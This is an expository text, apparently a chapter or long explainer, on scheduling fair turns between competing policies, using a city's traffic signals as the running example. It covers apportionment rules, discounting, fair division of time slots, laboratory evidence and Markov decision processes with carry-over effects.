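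Recovery is harder when some policies cannot take some turns, such as when a bus strike makes B useless for a week. Liu and Reis report that the best guarantee without advance notice then rises to (k − 1)/2 turns, or 4.5 turns for ten policies. *Online Fair Division under Eligibility Constraints* (2026) describes how the largest-shortfall rule can fail when an opponent offers a series of turns that only two parties can take, always choosing two with equal shortfalls. Each time, the winner's shortfall drops by half a turn and the loser's grows by half a turn. A party that loses every tie never gets a turn, although it was eligible for several. The city would at least need to vary how it breaks ties and decide beforehand whether B keeps its claim to a week in which it could not run.

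### Weeks of unequal weight, and other windows

A week in December may matter more to both groups than a week in August. Liu and Reis extended the bound to turns that carry different weights. The deviation, measured in weight, can always be kept to at most 1 − 1/(2k − 2) times the weight of the heaviest turn. Their method resembles Tijdeman's. A policy becomes a candidate once it is owed a small part of the current turn, and the candidate with the earliest deadline runs. To work out the deadlines, a city needs to know the coming weights and shares, which it could read off a calendar.

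All these bounds apply to counts that start in the first week. A new mayor who starts counting on taking office may see a larger gap. If the timetable repeats ABABA, for example, A gets both weeks 5 and 6, which is 0.8 turns more than the 1.2 it is due. The count for any later run of weeks is the difference between two counts from the first week, so its deviation is at most twice the bound.

Some mathematicians had conjectured that a suitable timetable could keep every window within one turn of the agreed shares. Liu and Reis disproved this with shares of 0.01, 0.48 and 0.51. A computer search over 100 periods found that even the best timetable has a window that is off by 1.32 turns. The parties should therefore agree on the date from which they count.

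### Seats, cabinet posts and assembly lines

Parliaments face nearly the same problem when they turn votes into whole numbers of seats, and so do factories that build several models on one line and want to produce each at a steady rate. Engineers call the factory version just-in-time sequencing. Li (2020) sets out the connections in *Webster Sequences, Apportionment Problems, and Just-In-Time Sequencing*. In apportionment, the quota condition requires each state's seats to equal its exact share rounded either down or up. A timetable meets that condition every week if its deviation never reaches one turn.

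Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved that no apportionment method can always satisfy this condition together with two others: that no state loses a seat when the house gains one, and that no state loses seats because its share of the population has grown. A timetable automatically meets the first of these two, because nobody can take back a week that has passed. Tijdeman's rule, which is closely related to a method of Balinski and Young's, also keeps within quota. It therefore cannot always meet the population condition, but this matters little unless the parties renegotiate their shares.

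With two policies, a formula can schedule the turns without a running count. A policy with share α gets its nth turn in week (n − 1/2)/α, rounded up. Before rounding, A's values are 0.83, 2.5 and 4.17, so A runs in weeks 1, 3 and 5. B's are 1.25 and 3.75, so B runs in weeks 2 and 4. Li calls these Webster sequences, after the apportionment method that rounds to the nearest whole number. With three policies, the formula can assign two of them to the same week. Li showed that for three irrational shares, under mild conditions, one policy can keep its exact weeks while the other two each move some turns by one week.

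Some governments use such sequences to share power. In *Sequential Apportionments from Stationary Divisor Methods*, Jones, Ohlinger and Wilson (2025) describe how Northern Ireland uses the D'Hondt method to decide the order in which parties choose cabinet posts. The method divides each party's assembly seats by one more than the number of posts the party already holds, and the party with the highest result chooses next. After the 2022 election, Sinn Féin had 27 seats, the Democratic Unionist Party 25, the Alliance Party 17 and the Ulster Unionist Party 9. Alliance had already received the justice ministry under a separate political agreement, so its 17 seats counted as 8.5 from the start. The remaining seven posts went, in order, to Sinn Féin, the Democratic Unionists, Sinn Féin, the Democratic Unionists, the Ulster Unionists, Sinn Féin and Alliance.

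The sequence was meant to spare the parties long negotiations, but the Democratic Unionists held up the formation of the executive, and the process finished only in 2024. An agreed order settles whose turn it is, but it cannot make anyone take part. Cabinet posts also differ in value, so a party may do better by not choosing its favourite first, and strategic choices can leave every party worse off. The traffic timetable avoids strategic choices because a party has nothing to choose when its turn comes.

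D'Hondt has a reputation for favouring large parties, and Jones and colleagues show more precisely that large parties get their seats earlier in the sequence. If A has a weight of 3 and B has a weight of 2, with ties going to the larger party, D'Hondt gives ABAAB and Webster's method gives ABABA. A gets three weeks in five either way, but under D'Hondt its third week comes in week 4 instead of week 5. This difference matters to impatient parties, but not to those who only look at the totals for each cycle.

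### When early weeks are worth more

Suppose both groups have the same discount factor of 0.9 per week. Week 1 then has a weight of 1, week 2 has 0.9, week 3 has 0.81, and so on. A policy's discounted share is the total weight of its weeks divided by the total weight of all weeks. For a repeating five-week cycle, the first five weights are enough to calculate this, and they add up to 4.095. In the cycle ABABA, policy A runs in weeks 1, 3 and 5, which have weights of 1, 0.81 and 0.656, so its share is 2.466/4.095, or 0.602.

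| Repeated order | Largest deviation in turns | A's discounted share | Group 1's average | Group 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABABA | 0.4 | 0.602 | 6.01 | 5.99 |
| BAAAB | 0.6 | 0.596 | 5.98 | 6.02 |
| ABAAB | 0.6 | 0.620 | 6.10 | 5.90 |
| AAABB | 1.2 | 0.662 | 6.31 | 5.69 |
| BBAAA | 1.2 | 0.536 | 5.68 | 6.32 |

Every order in the table gives A three weeks in five, yet A's discounted share ranges from 0.536 to 0.662. Group 1 loses about a tenth of its average payoff if the city runs BBAAA instead of AAABB. Of the ten possible orders, ABABA gives A the discounted share closest to 0.6. Spreading the turns evenly is therefore a good policy even for impatient parties, unless switching has serious drawbacks.

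The weighted bound explains why. With two policies, a timetable can keep the discounted deviation within half of the first week's weight. The weights of all future weeks add up to 10 times the first week's, so A's share can stay within 0.05 of its target. AAABB and BBAAA both miss the target by more than that.

A weekly discount factor of 0.9 is extreme if it reflects only impatience, because a benefit a year away would be worth less than half a percent of the same benefit today. At a more ordinary 0.999 per week, which is about 5% a year, even AAABB gives A a share of 0.6006. But the factor can also reflect doubt that the deal will last. Perfectly patient residents would also use a factor of 0.9 if they saw a one in ten chance each week that the deal would collapse, returning everyone to the old signals and a payoff of zero. A factor of 0.9 per turn is also unremarkable if turns last a year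 or longer.

### Hitting the shares exactly

ABABA misses the target by 0.002, but it's possible to remove even this error without a lottery. Earlier proofs about repeated games with a shared discount factor had let the players coordinate on a public random draw. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) showed in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* that the proofs could do without one. Their first lemma, which they credit to Sylvain Sorin (1986), is that with m policies and a discount factor above 1 − 1/m, some fixed sequence gives every policy exactly its target share of discounted time. The threshold is 1/2 for two policies, 2/3 for three and 9/10 for ten.

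The procedure for generating the sequence first scales the weekly weights to sum to 1. If each week counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first week's weight is 0.1 and the second's is 0.09. Each policy starts with a claim equal to its target share. Every week, the policy with the largest remaining claim runs, and that week's weight is subtracted from its claim.

| Week | Weight of the week | A's claim | B's claim | Policy |
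|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.400 | A |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.500 | 0.400 | A |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.410 | 0.400 | A |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.329 | 0.400 | B |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.329 | 0.327 | A |
| 6 | 0.059 | 0.263 | 0.327 | B |

The procedure works because the claims always add up to R, the weight of the weeks still to come. The largest of m claims must be at least R/m, and the coming week weighs (1 − δ)R, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is above 1 − 1/m, then 1 − δ is below 1/m, so the largest claim always covers the week and no claim becomes negative. Since the sum of the claims shrinks towards zero as the weeks pass, each claim does too, and each policy ends up with exactly what it was due.

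This sequence becomes less favorable to group 1 after the first three weeks. After AAA, the remaining weeks have a total weight of 0.729, and A is due 0.329 of that, or 45%. Group 1 can then expect an average of only 5.26, although it bargained for 6. The procedure keeps the weight still due to each option roughly equal from then on, so A gets 8 of the next 17 weeks, about half instead of three-fifths. Because group 1 receives its advantage in the first three weeks, it then has good reason to ask to renegotiate.

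Under repeated ABABA, both groups face the same prospects at the start of every cycle. For a city, that benefit surely outweighs an error of 0.002. Fudenberg and Maskin needed exactness because, in some of their games, a player has to punish another by acting at random, and will do so only if exactly indifferent between the actions. Their second lemma also keeps the remaining payoffs close to the target at every date if the players are patient enough, which matters when parties can walk away.

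### Why impatient parties cannot split everything

Below the threshold, some mixtures are impossible. With a discount factor of 0.3, the first week carries 70% of the total weight. A's share is therefore at least 0.7 if A runs that week and at most 0.3 if B does, so no timetable can give A a share of 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.4, the first week carries exactly 60% of the weight, and the only timetable that gives A a share of 0.6 runs A in the first week and B in every later week.

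The lemma's threshold is the lowest that works for every mixture. When m policies have equal shares, the first week can carry at most 1/m of the total weight, because otherwise the policy that runs that week would already exceed its share.

Whether a timetable can meet the agreed shares depends on the discount factor per turn, which the city can change by adjusting the length of turns. With a factor of 0.9 a year, five-year turns have a factor of 0.59. That is high enough for any mixture of two policies but not for an equal split among three, because the first turn would carry 41% of the weight, more than a one-third share. Yearly turns would make the equal split possible. If the parties can't shorten the turns, a lottery can still deliver it in expectation.

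### Who goes first

Even above the threshold, going first is an advantage. If the groups had agreed on equal shares, repeating AB at a discount factor of 0.9 would give A a share of 1/1.9, or 0.526, and B only 0.474. Either group would get 0.26 points a week more by going first than by going second.

Letting B go first in every second pair removes most of the advantage of going first. Repeating ABBA gives A a share of 0.503. Repeating ABBABAAB, which is ABBA followed by the same pattern with A and B swapped, gives A 0.5006. When the agreed shares are equal and A wins the first tie, the exact procedure starts with these same eight weeks and continues until the split is exactly even.

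A coin toss can still decide who goes first, but the result matters little once the city has chosen a balanced order, because ABBA and BAAB differ by only 0.03 points a week.

Carpools face the same question, because the members have to take turns driving. In a talk on the problem, the computer scientist Claire Mathieu describes a scheme in which every pair of members alternates and chance decides only who drives first. Groups of more than two can avoid even that draw. If each pair just alternates, according to *Fairness in Carpooling*, a member of a group of n can end up as much as (n − 1)/2 turns away from a fair share, because going first can put a member half a turn ahead in each pair, and the same person may go first in every pair. The members can reduce this imbalance by numbering themselves and fixing who goes first in each pair, so that everyone goes first with about half of the others.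 This cuts the worst case to (n − 1)/4, which for five people is one turn instead of two.

Two groups of residents form only one pair, so they can't balance first turns this way. They can toss a coin, or give one side the first week in exchange for something else. With shares of 3/5 and 2/5, the choice hardly matters, because if they ran BAAAB instead of ABABA, group 2 would get the first week and group 1 would lose about 0.03 points a week.

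## Timetables for parties who value early turns differently

ABABA suits two groups with the same discount factor because any given turn matters equally to both. If one group is less patient, it can trade later turns for earlier ones, and both groups can end up better off than under any lottery with fixed probabilities.

Suppose the city changes policy at most once a year. Many drivers in group 1 expect to move away, so the group multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.6 for each year it must wait. Group 2 multiplies by 0.95. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights that the groups put on each year begin like this:

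| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's weight | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Group 2's weight | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.039 |

Running A instead of B moves 5 points a week from group 2 to group 1. Starting from ABABA, the groups could swap years 2 and 3, so that A runs in year 2 and B in year 3. Group 1's discounted average rises by 5 × (0.240 − 0.144), or 0.48, and group 2's falls by only 0.01. If group 1 then gives up A in year 5, it loses 0.26 and group 2 gains 0.20. After both changes, each group is about 0.2 points a week better off. *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting* (Kochov and Song, 2020) describes such a trade as a loan in which the impatient player borrows from the patient one and repays later.

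| Timetable, in years | Group 1's average | Group 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery with 3/5 on A | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| ABABA, repeated | 6.23 | 6.00 |
| A for two years, then B for good | 6.20 | 8.51 |
| A for three years, then B for good | 6.92 | 8.29 |
| A for five years, then B for good | 7.61 | 7.87 |
| B for two years, then A for good | 4.80 | 4.49 |

Every lottery with fixed probabilities gives the groups payoffs that add up to 12, while three years of A followed by B gives them more than 15. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that two players who discount differently can usually reach payoffs in a repeated game that they could not get by mixing its one-period outcomes, whereas players who discount equally can get exactly the payoffs that such mixing allows. Fujishige and Chen (2013) added that a longer horizon generally pushes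 the Pareto frontier further out, because it leaves more room for trade. A lottery could achieve the same gain if its probabilities changed from year to year.

When the groups were equally patient, shortening the turns made their order unimportant. Here it would give up the gains from their different patience. If the city alternated weekly, both groups would be back at about 6, whereas two unbroken years of A still give 6.20 and 8.51. The city also has to know which group is impatient. If it gets this wrong and lets the patient group go first, as in the last row of the table, both groups end up worse off than under policy C, which gives them 5 each.

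The trade also complicates target shares, because a target such as "three-fifths for A" is not definite until the groups agree whose weights to use. If A runs for three years and B runs from then on, A's share of the time is 78% by group 1's weights and 14% by group 2's.

### Whether the loan gets repaid

Once A's years are over, group 1 has had its benefit and faces B permanently. Lehrer and Pauzner showed that players can't always sustain such a plan, however patient they are, even if it gives each of them more overall than they could secure alone. Kochov and Song use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why. In that game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An efficient trade ends with the patient player defecting forever while the impatient player keeps cooperating. The plan fails because the impatient player could do better by defecting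 too.

In the traffic example, group 1 has less reason to abandon the timetable, because it gets 3 a week under B and would get 0 from the old signals. But if group 1 could elect a mayor who would impose something worth 4 to it, it would do so at the handover.

Promising group 1 some later turns does little to prevent this. Suppose that after two years of A the city repeats BBBBA instead of running B permanently. At the handover, group 1's prospects rise only from 3 to 3.28, because it hardly values a turn five years away. Group 2's average over the whole timetable falls from 8.51 to 7.70.

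### A fair share by each party's own measure

Mackenzie and Komornik (2023), in *Fairly taking turns*, asked when parties with different patience can divide an endless sequence of time slots fairly without using chance. Each slot goes to one of n parties, and the slots a party receives form its schedule. Each party assigns every slot a weight, and its weights add up to 1. In the traffic example, A runs in group 1's slots and B runs in group 2's.

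Three standards of fairness apply to dividing turns among n parties. Perfect equity requires every party to value every schedule at exactly 1/n of the total. A division is envy-free if no party prefers another's schedule to its own. It is proportional if every party values its own schedule at 1/n of the total or more.

The patience condition is that, at every slot, a party values all later slots together at least n − 1 times as much as that slot. With a constant discount factor δ, the later slots are worth δ/(1 − δ) times the present one, so δ must be at least (n − 1)/n. This is essentially the threshold for exact mixtures under a shared discount factor, because there too the first slot must not be worth more than a full share. The condition doesn't require a constant discount factor, so it also covers a party that cares more about some years than others.

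When all parties have identical preferences, they can achieve perfect equity with the exact procedure for a shared discount factor. Mackenzie and Komornik proved that they can also achieve it by giving each slot to any party whose total it wouldn't push above 1/n. The patience condition guarantees that there is always such a party.

Perfect equity can be impossible even for two parties if they discount the future differently. A party with a discount factor of 1/2 values only two schedules at exactly half of the total: the first slot alone, and every slot after it. A more patient party values the first slot at less than half and the remaining slots at more than half, so neither way of dividing the slots is equal for both.

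### The largest-shortfall rule fails

When the parties have equal targets and share a discount factor, the exact procedure gives each slot to whichever party has received the least value so far. Mackenzie and Komornik point out that this procedure can fail when one party has a discount factor of 0.51 and the other 0.99.

Suppose the impatient party wins the tie for the first slot, which it values at 0.49. The patient party values a slot at 0.01 or less, so it needs the next 68 slots to catch up. By then, the remaining slots are worth practically nothing to the impatient party, so it stays at 0.49 and never reaches its half.

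If the patient party wins the tie instead, the impatient party gets the second slot, worth 0.25 to it, and then waits 28 slots. It ends with about 0.25, half of what it was due. The rule compares the two totals correctly at every step, but it doesn't account for how fast the remaining slots lose value for the impatient party.

### Divide and choose

Two parties can avoid this failure by using divide and choose. The divider goes through the slots in order, putting each one in a first basket unless that would raise the basket's value above one half of the total by the divider's own weights, and puts the rest in a second basket. Mackenzie and Komornik proved that the divider then values both baskets at exactly one half, provided the divider's discount factor is at least 1/2. The other party takes whichever basket it prefers, so neither envies the other.

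In the traffic example, the divider gets exactly what an even lottery would give it and the chooser gets all the gain, so it matters a great deal who divides. If group 1 divides, the first basket contains years 1, 4, 8, 12, 13 and so on. Group 2 takes the other basket, which it values at more than 0.6. Group 1 then averages 5.5 a week and group 2 more than 7. If group 2 divides, the first basket starts with years 1 to 13, and group 1 takes it because it puts almost all its weight on those years. Group 1 then averages nearly 8 a week and group 2 averages 6.5.

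The first of these divisions is also inefficient, because two years of A followed by B gives both groups more. Mackenzie and Komornik proved that whenever a proportional division exists, there is one that is also efficient, but they don't expect their procedures to find it.

These methods need forecasts, because Mackenzie and Komornik proved that no procedure can guarantee both parties half the value if it assigns each slot knowing only how much they value the slots up to that point. In their example, both parties value the first slot at 0.39 of the total. The party that gets it values the next three at 0.30, 0.11 and 0.10, and needs at least one of them to reach half. The other party values each of those three at 0.13, so if it loses one of them as well as the first slot, it gets at most 0.48. Giving the first slot to the other party would have worked, but nobody could have known that from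 the first slot's values alone.

### Three or more parties

Mackenzie and Komornik give two procedures that produce a proportional division for three parties with discount factors of at least 2/3. In the simpler one, the parties consider the slots in order and fill a shared basket. Each party raises a flag if adding the slot would make the basket worth more than 1/3 to it. If nobody raises a flag, the slot goes in. If exactly one party does, the slot goes in and that party leaves with the basket. If more than one does, the slot is skipped. If the slots run out before anyone has taken the basket, it goes to a party that values it at exactly 1/3.

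The two remaining parties fill a second basket in the same way, and the last party gets the rest. That party values each of the other two baskets at no more than 1/3, so the rest is worth at least 1/3 to it.

This proof doesn't extend to four parties, because the slots left after the first round may be too uneven for later rounds. *Patience ensures fairness* (Brandl and Mackenzie, 2023) solves this by holding slots back. For n parties, it splits the sequence into n − 1 interleaved series, opens one in the first round and adds another in each later round. This gives a proportional division for any number of parties if every discount factor is at least (2n − 3)/(2n − 2), which is 5/6 for four parties and 17/18 for ten.

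Mackenzie and Komornik had conjectured that (n − 1)/n is enough, or 3/4 for four parties. For four or more parties, the range between the two thresholds is still unresolved.

Envy-free divisions are much harder to guarantee. Brandl and Mackenzie proved that they exist for any number n of parties who are patient enough and never prefer a later slot to an earlier one. Their method adapts a cake-cutting procedure, and each cut roughly triples the patience required. The bound on the number of cuts is a tower of six n's, each the exponent of the one before, so the required discount factor is indistinguishable from 1 in practice. They leave open whether parties who sometimes prefer later slots can also avoid envy, and whether an envy-free division can also be efficient.

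A city with many parties would probably settle for round-robin, in which the parties take turns in a fixed order. If nobody prefers later slots, removing a single slot from the envied party's schedule eliminates any envy. If every discount factor is at least 1 − ε, the values a party assigns to any two of the schedules differ by at most ε. With factors of 0.95, that difference is at most 0.05, but for a party with a factor of 0.6 it could be as large as 0.4.

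A round-robin timetable doesn't depend on how patient the parties say they are, so nobody can gain by lying about it. It also doesn't take advantage of differences in patience. In the traffic example, repeating AB gives the groups 6.13 and 6.44 points, while two years of A followed by B would raise group 2's score by two points without lowering group 1's.

### Do people make these trades?

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested this with 204 participants in a Princeton laboratory. Pairs repeatedly played a game with two ways to coordinate, one giving 6 points to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other the reverse. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing. After each round, each player stayed in the game with a fixed probability, which works like a discount factor. Players made choices in blocks of 12 rounds and learned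 which rounds had counted only after each block. They could chat before each game but not during it.

Each participant played ten games, and the researchers drew new pairs at random after each one. They ran four treatments and focused on the last five games, because participants were still learning in the first five and played less consistently.

| Continuation probabilities | Games with turn-taking | Games with a trade over time |
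|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 53% | 19% |
| 90% and 90% | 91% | 0% |
| 40% and 30% | 39% | 22% |
| 90% and 30% | 1% | 93% |

In the last treatment, the impatient player typically took the high payoff for the first two or three rounds and the patient player took it from then on. Switching after two rounds maximises the players' total. In discounted terms, it gives the impatient player 5.55 points a round and the patient player 5.05, compared with 4.85 and 3.37 if they alternate with the impatient player first. Most pairs who traded switched after three rounds, which is slightly better for the impatient player.

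Even a small difference in patience helped players decide who should go first. When both players had a 30% chance of continuing, 10% of conversations ended without an agreement, compared with fewer than 1% when one player's chance was 40% and the other's was 30%. In the unequal case, the less patient player, with the 30% chance, went first in 85% of the agreements to take simple turns.

Agranov and colleagues saw nobody break an agreement to trade in the 90% and 30% treatment. This is encouraging, but the impatient player had little reason to break one. After three rounds at a 30% continuation probability, the next round has less than a 3% chance of counting. Drivers who are merely impatient will still live in the city when B takes over and will care about that year's traffic as much as anyone, so they would have more reason to break an agreement. The participants also knew each other's continuation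 probabilities exactly, which a city couldn't know about its residents.

### What the controller has to remember

An AI system that carries out such a trade must track how far the trade has progressed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The discounted values sum to 3.00 for always working, 3.20 for playing once and then always working, and 1.00 for always playing. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up always playing, which has the lowest total of the three.

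A traffic controller could make the same mistake. Suppose it maximises the sum of the two groups' discounted averages, using the weights in the first table of this section. Its best plan is to run A for five years and then switch to B. But if it repeats the calculation every year with the first year's weights, 0.40 for group 1 and 0.05 for group 2, it always chooses A for the current year. It never switches to B, so the groups get 8 and 4 instead of 7.61 and 7.87.

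Pitis proved that this problem is general. Suppose the combined preferences meet Harsanyi's conditions, so that the combined value is a weighted sum of the parties' values, and suppose these preferences rank tomorrow's options the same way today as they will tomorrow. If the weights are constant, the combined discount factor must equal each party's own, which is impossible when the parties' factors differ. The system's reward, the number it is built to accumulate, must therefore depend on history as well as on the current situation and action.

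To correct this, the controller multiplies each party's weight by that party's discount factor after every step. After five years, group 1's weight has fallen from 0.40 to 0.031 and group 2's from 0.05 to 0.039, so the controller switches to B and stays there. It has to store only one number per party, which is far less than a full record of the past. If the discount factors are constant, it needs only a clock that counts from the date of the agreement. But if a software update reset the clock, group 1 would get another five years of A.

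Keeping strictly to the plan also has a drawback, because the first year's preferences then govern every later year. After ten years, group 2's weight is about 12 times group 1's, even though new drivers have moved in who never agreed to the trade. Resetting the weights at fixed intervals would give them a say, but the trade would start over each time.

Pitis prefers a gradual version called historical discounting, which blends the inherited weights with new ones at every step. In a variant of the work example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. An agent that ignores the past plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.64 by the first day's preferences. One that puts 90% of the weight on the past plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.11. Holding the agent to its first plan forever would be worth 3.20, so giving some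 weight to the later preferences reduces the value by only 3%.

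## Switching policies when past actions leave effects

A timetable with three weeks of A in every five gives both groups 6 points a week only if a week of B is worth the same whatever the city ran before it. With carry-over, the value of a week of B depends on the previous policy, because many commuters keep the routes they chose under A for a while after the city switches to B. The order of the weeks then changes what the groups receive, even if both groups are perfectly patient.

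### Counting weeks by what came before

A Markov decision process can represent carry-over because it lets the value of an action depend on the current state. In the simplest version for the city, the state is whether travellers have car habits or bus habits. Each week the city runs A or B, and by the end of the week travellers have adapted to it. In the first week after a change, each group gets c points less than usual.

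A timetable's state-action frequencies are the shares of weeks that it spends on each combination of state and action.

| | Car habits, A runs | Car habits, B runs | Bus habits, A runs | Bus habits, B runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/5 of A always plus 2/5 of B always | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| ABABA, repeated | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| AAABB, repeated | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A fresh draw every week | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

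The schedule ABABA runs B in 40% of weeks, as agreed, but each week of B follows a week of A, so travellers are never already used to B when it runs. The groups therefore don't get the mixture they bargained for.

Long-run averages depend only on these frequencies. With finitely many states and actions, a group's average payoff is the sum of each frequency times the payoff of that state and action. *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) extends this to infinitely many states under some conditions. It also shows that the achievable frequencies form a convex set whose corners come from deterministic stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

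The table's two middle columns are the weeks that lose c because the policy changed. Both groups therefore average 6 − 0.8c under ABABA and 6 − 0.4c under AAABB. A fresh weekly draw gives 6 − 0.48c in expectation, because it changes policy in only 48% of weeks. So when c is positive, the most evenly spread timetable, ABABA, is worse on average than the weekly draw. The city can still do better than the draw without using chance, but it has to run each policy for longer before switching, as in AAABB.

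### How long each policy should run

| Repeated order | Changes per five weeks | Average payoff | Largest deviation in turns | Level with C when c is | Level with A alone when c is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABABA | 4 | 6 − 0.8c | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| AAABB | 2 | 6 − 0.4c | 1.2 | 2.50 | 0.86 |
| AABBA | 2 | 6 − 0.4c | 0.8 | 2.50 | 0.86 |
| AAABBBBAAA | 1 | 6 − 0.2c | 1.2 | 5.00 | 1.72 |

ABABA loses its advantage over C at c = 1.25, where each group gets 5 under either option. For groups that accept Nash's rule, the limit on c is much lower, because ABABA's product of payoffs falls below the 32 from A alone once c passes 0.43.

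AABBA, in the third row, is the same endless sequence as AAABB with a different starting week, so it has the same number of changes. Starting in the middle of a block of A cuts the largest deviation from 1.2 turns to 0.8. It also helps if the groups are impatient. At a weekly discount factor of 0.9, A's discounted share is 0.624 under AABBA and 0.662 under AAABB. Starting mid-block also lets the city double the length of the blocks, as in the last row, without exceeding AAABB's deviation.

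Suppose the city runs A for 3n weeks and B for 2n, starting halfway through a block of A. It changes policy twice every 5n weeks, so each group loses 0.4c/n a week. The largest deviation is 0.6n turns. Doubling n halves the loss but doubles the deviation, so the parties have to decide how much a temporary shortfall matters. If they would give up h points a week to reduce the largest deviation by one turn, the total weekly loss, counting the deviation, is 0.4c/n + 0.6hn, which is lowest at n = √(2c/(3h)).

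With c = 1 and h = 0.05, this gives n = 3.65. The best whole number is 4, or 12 weeks of A and then 8 weeks of B. Both groups average 5.9, and A gets at most 2.4 turns ahead or behind. At that point, one group is 12 points below where it should be under the agreement. Because of the square root, quadrupling the loss from each change only doubles the best block length, so blocks needn't be very long even when that loss is large.

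### Blocks that grow

With blocks of fixed length, the loss from switching never disappears. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies*, removed it by letting the blocks grow. One of their examples has the same structure as the city's habits, with two states and an action that determines the next state. The target is to spend half the time settled in each state and no time moving between them. No stationary policy that starts in one of the states can achieve this. A sequence that stays one period in the first state, two in the second, three in the first, and so on achieves it in the limit, because the switches become rarer.

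A common way of computing policies can fail in this example. It finds the best frequencies by linear programming and then derives a rule for each state from them. For the city's mixture, the derived rule would be to run A when travellers have car habits and B when they have bus habits. A city that started with A would then keep A permanently, and group 2 would never get a week of B. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-state example of this failure, in which the linear program's solution divides the time equally between two states but the derived policy never leaves the first.

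Mannor and Tsitsiklis's general construction works in rounds:

1. In round k, each policy gets a block of about 2k periods times its target share. For shares of 3/5 and 2/5, A's blocks last 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 weeks in the first five rounds, and B's last 0, 2, 2, 4 and 4.
2. Before a policy's block starts, the controller steers the system back to the state in which that policy last stopped. These transitional periods don't count towards the block.
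3. The policy then continues as if nothing had interrupted it.

Because of the second step, B's blocks would look just like one long run of B if they were joined together. B therefore contributes its own long-run frequencies to the sum, weighted by its share. For the traffic signals, the handover state would be the queues when B last stopped, and the controller would roughly recreate those queues before B resumed.

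Both the number of changes and the temporary shortfall grow with the square root of elapsed time, so both shrink to zero as a fraction of it. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that the frequencies converge to the target with probability 1, and that the probability of being off by any given amount falls exponentially with time. Their results require the process to be weakly communicating, meaning that the controller can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy.

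Even with square-root growth, A's blocks in the city would last about six months after ten years, and group 2 would have to wait that long for each handover. *Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem local instability. A policy can have perfect long-run frequencies but be far from them over any period that people care about. For a city, fixed blocks of 12 and 8 weeks are surely more sensible than blocks that grow forever, since the fixed blocks lose only 0.1 points a week at c = 1.

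Mannor and Tsitsiklis also proved that, conversely, under any policy, including those that depend on the past, the probability that the observed frequencies lie outside the convex set by more than a given distance falls exponentially with time. Clever timing therefore can't beat the mixtures in the long run. If both groups care only about long-run averages, they gain nothing by trading early turns for later ones.

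### Switching at a state that keeps coming back

The city needs long blocks for its habits because no state keeps recurring under both policies. Travellers always have car habits under A alone and never have them under B alone. Queues, however, are gone by four in the morning, whichever policy ran the day before. What happens next doesn't depend on how the roads became empty, so a day of B produces the same queues after a day of A as after another day of B. If only queues mattered, the city could switch every night and still get the exact mixture.

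Researchers developed three ways of using such a state, mostly for a problem studied in Beutler and Ross's *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (1985), in which the controller maximises one long-run average while keeping another within a limit. In the city's case, the controller could maximise group 1's average while keeping group 2's at 6 or more.

Ross (1989) proved in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that with K limits, some optimal stationary policy chooses at random in at most K states. With two groups there is one limit, so the controller needs to choose at random in at most one state, and its action in every other state is fixed. That one state might be when exactly twelve cars and eight pedestrians are waiting.

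Ross then showed that a deterministic round-robin policy is also optimal when there is one limit. If the coin would favour cars with probability 3/5, the controller can favour cars on three of every five visits to that state, in a fixed rotation. Ross's theorems assume that every deterministic stationary policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. The habits example violates this assumption, because a city that keeps whichever policy ran last can settle in either state.

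*Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains* (Altman and Shwartz, 1993) alternates between whole policies, an approach that suits a city that has already verified A and B. The parties pick a state that both policies keep reaching, such as an empty junction. The controller runs A until the junction has emptied an agreed number of times, then B until it has emptied a second agreed number of times, and repeats.

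Counting rounds can give the wrong split of time if rounds of A and B differ in length. Suppose the junction empties every two minutes on average under A and every three minutes under B. Three rounds of A take six minutes on average, and so do two rounds of B, so A gets only half the time. To give A three-fifths, the controller needs nine rounds of A (18 minutes) for every four of B (12 minutes). Altman and Shwartz point out that time-sharing is more flexible than a stationary policy, since the controller can adjust the numbers as it learns how the system behaves. With infinitely many states, time-sharing can also be optimal and easy to compute when no optimal stationary policy is available.

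**Steering.** Ma and Makowski (1999), in *Steering policies for controlled Markov chains under a recurrence condition*, define a steering policy as one that alternates between two stationary policies so that a running average tracks a desired value. The controller compares the average so far with the target each time the system returns to the chosen state, so the number of rounds under each policy isn't fixed. If the average is too low, the controller uses the policy that raises it. Otherwise it uses the other policy. Either way, it keeps that policy until the next return. Ross had conjectured that steering is also optimal, and noted that it needs hardly more storage than a policy without memory.

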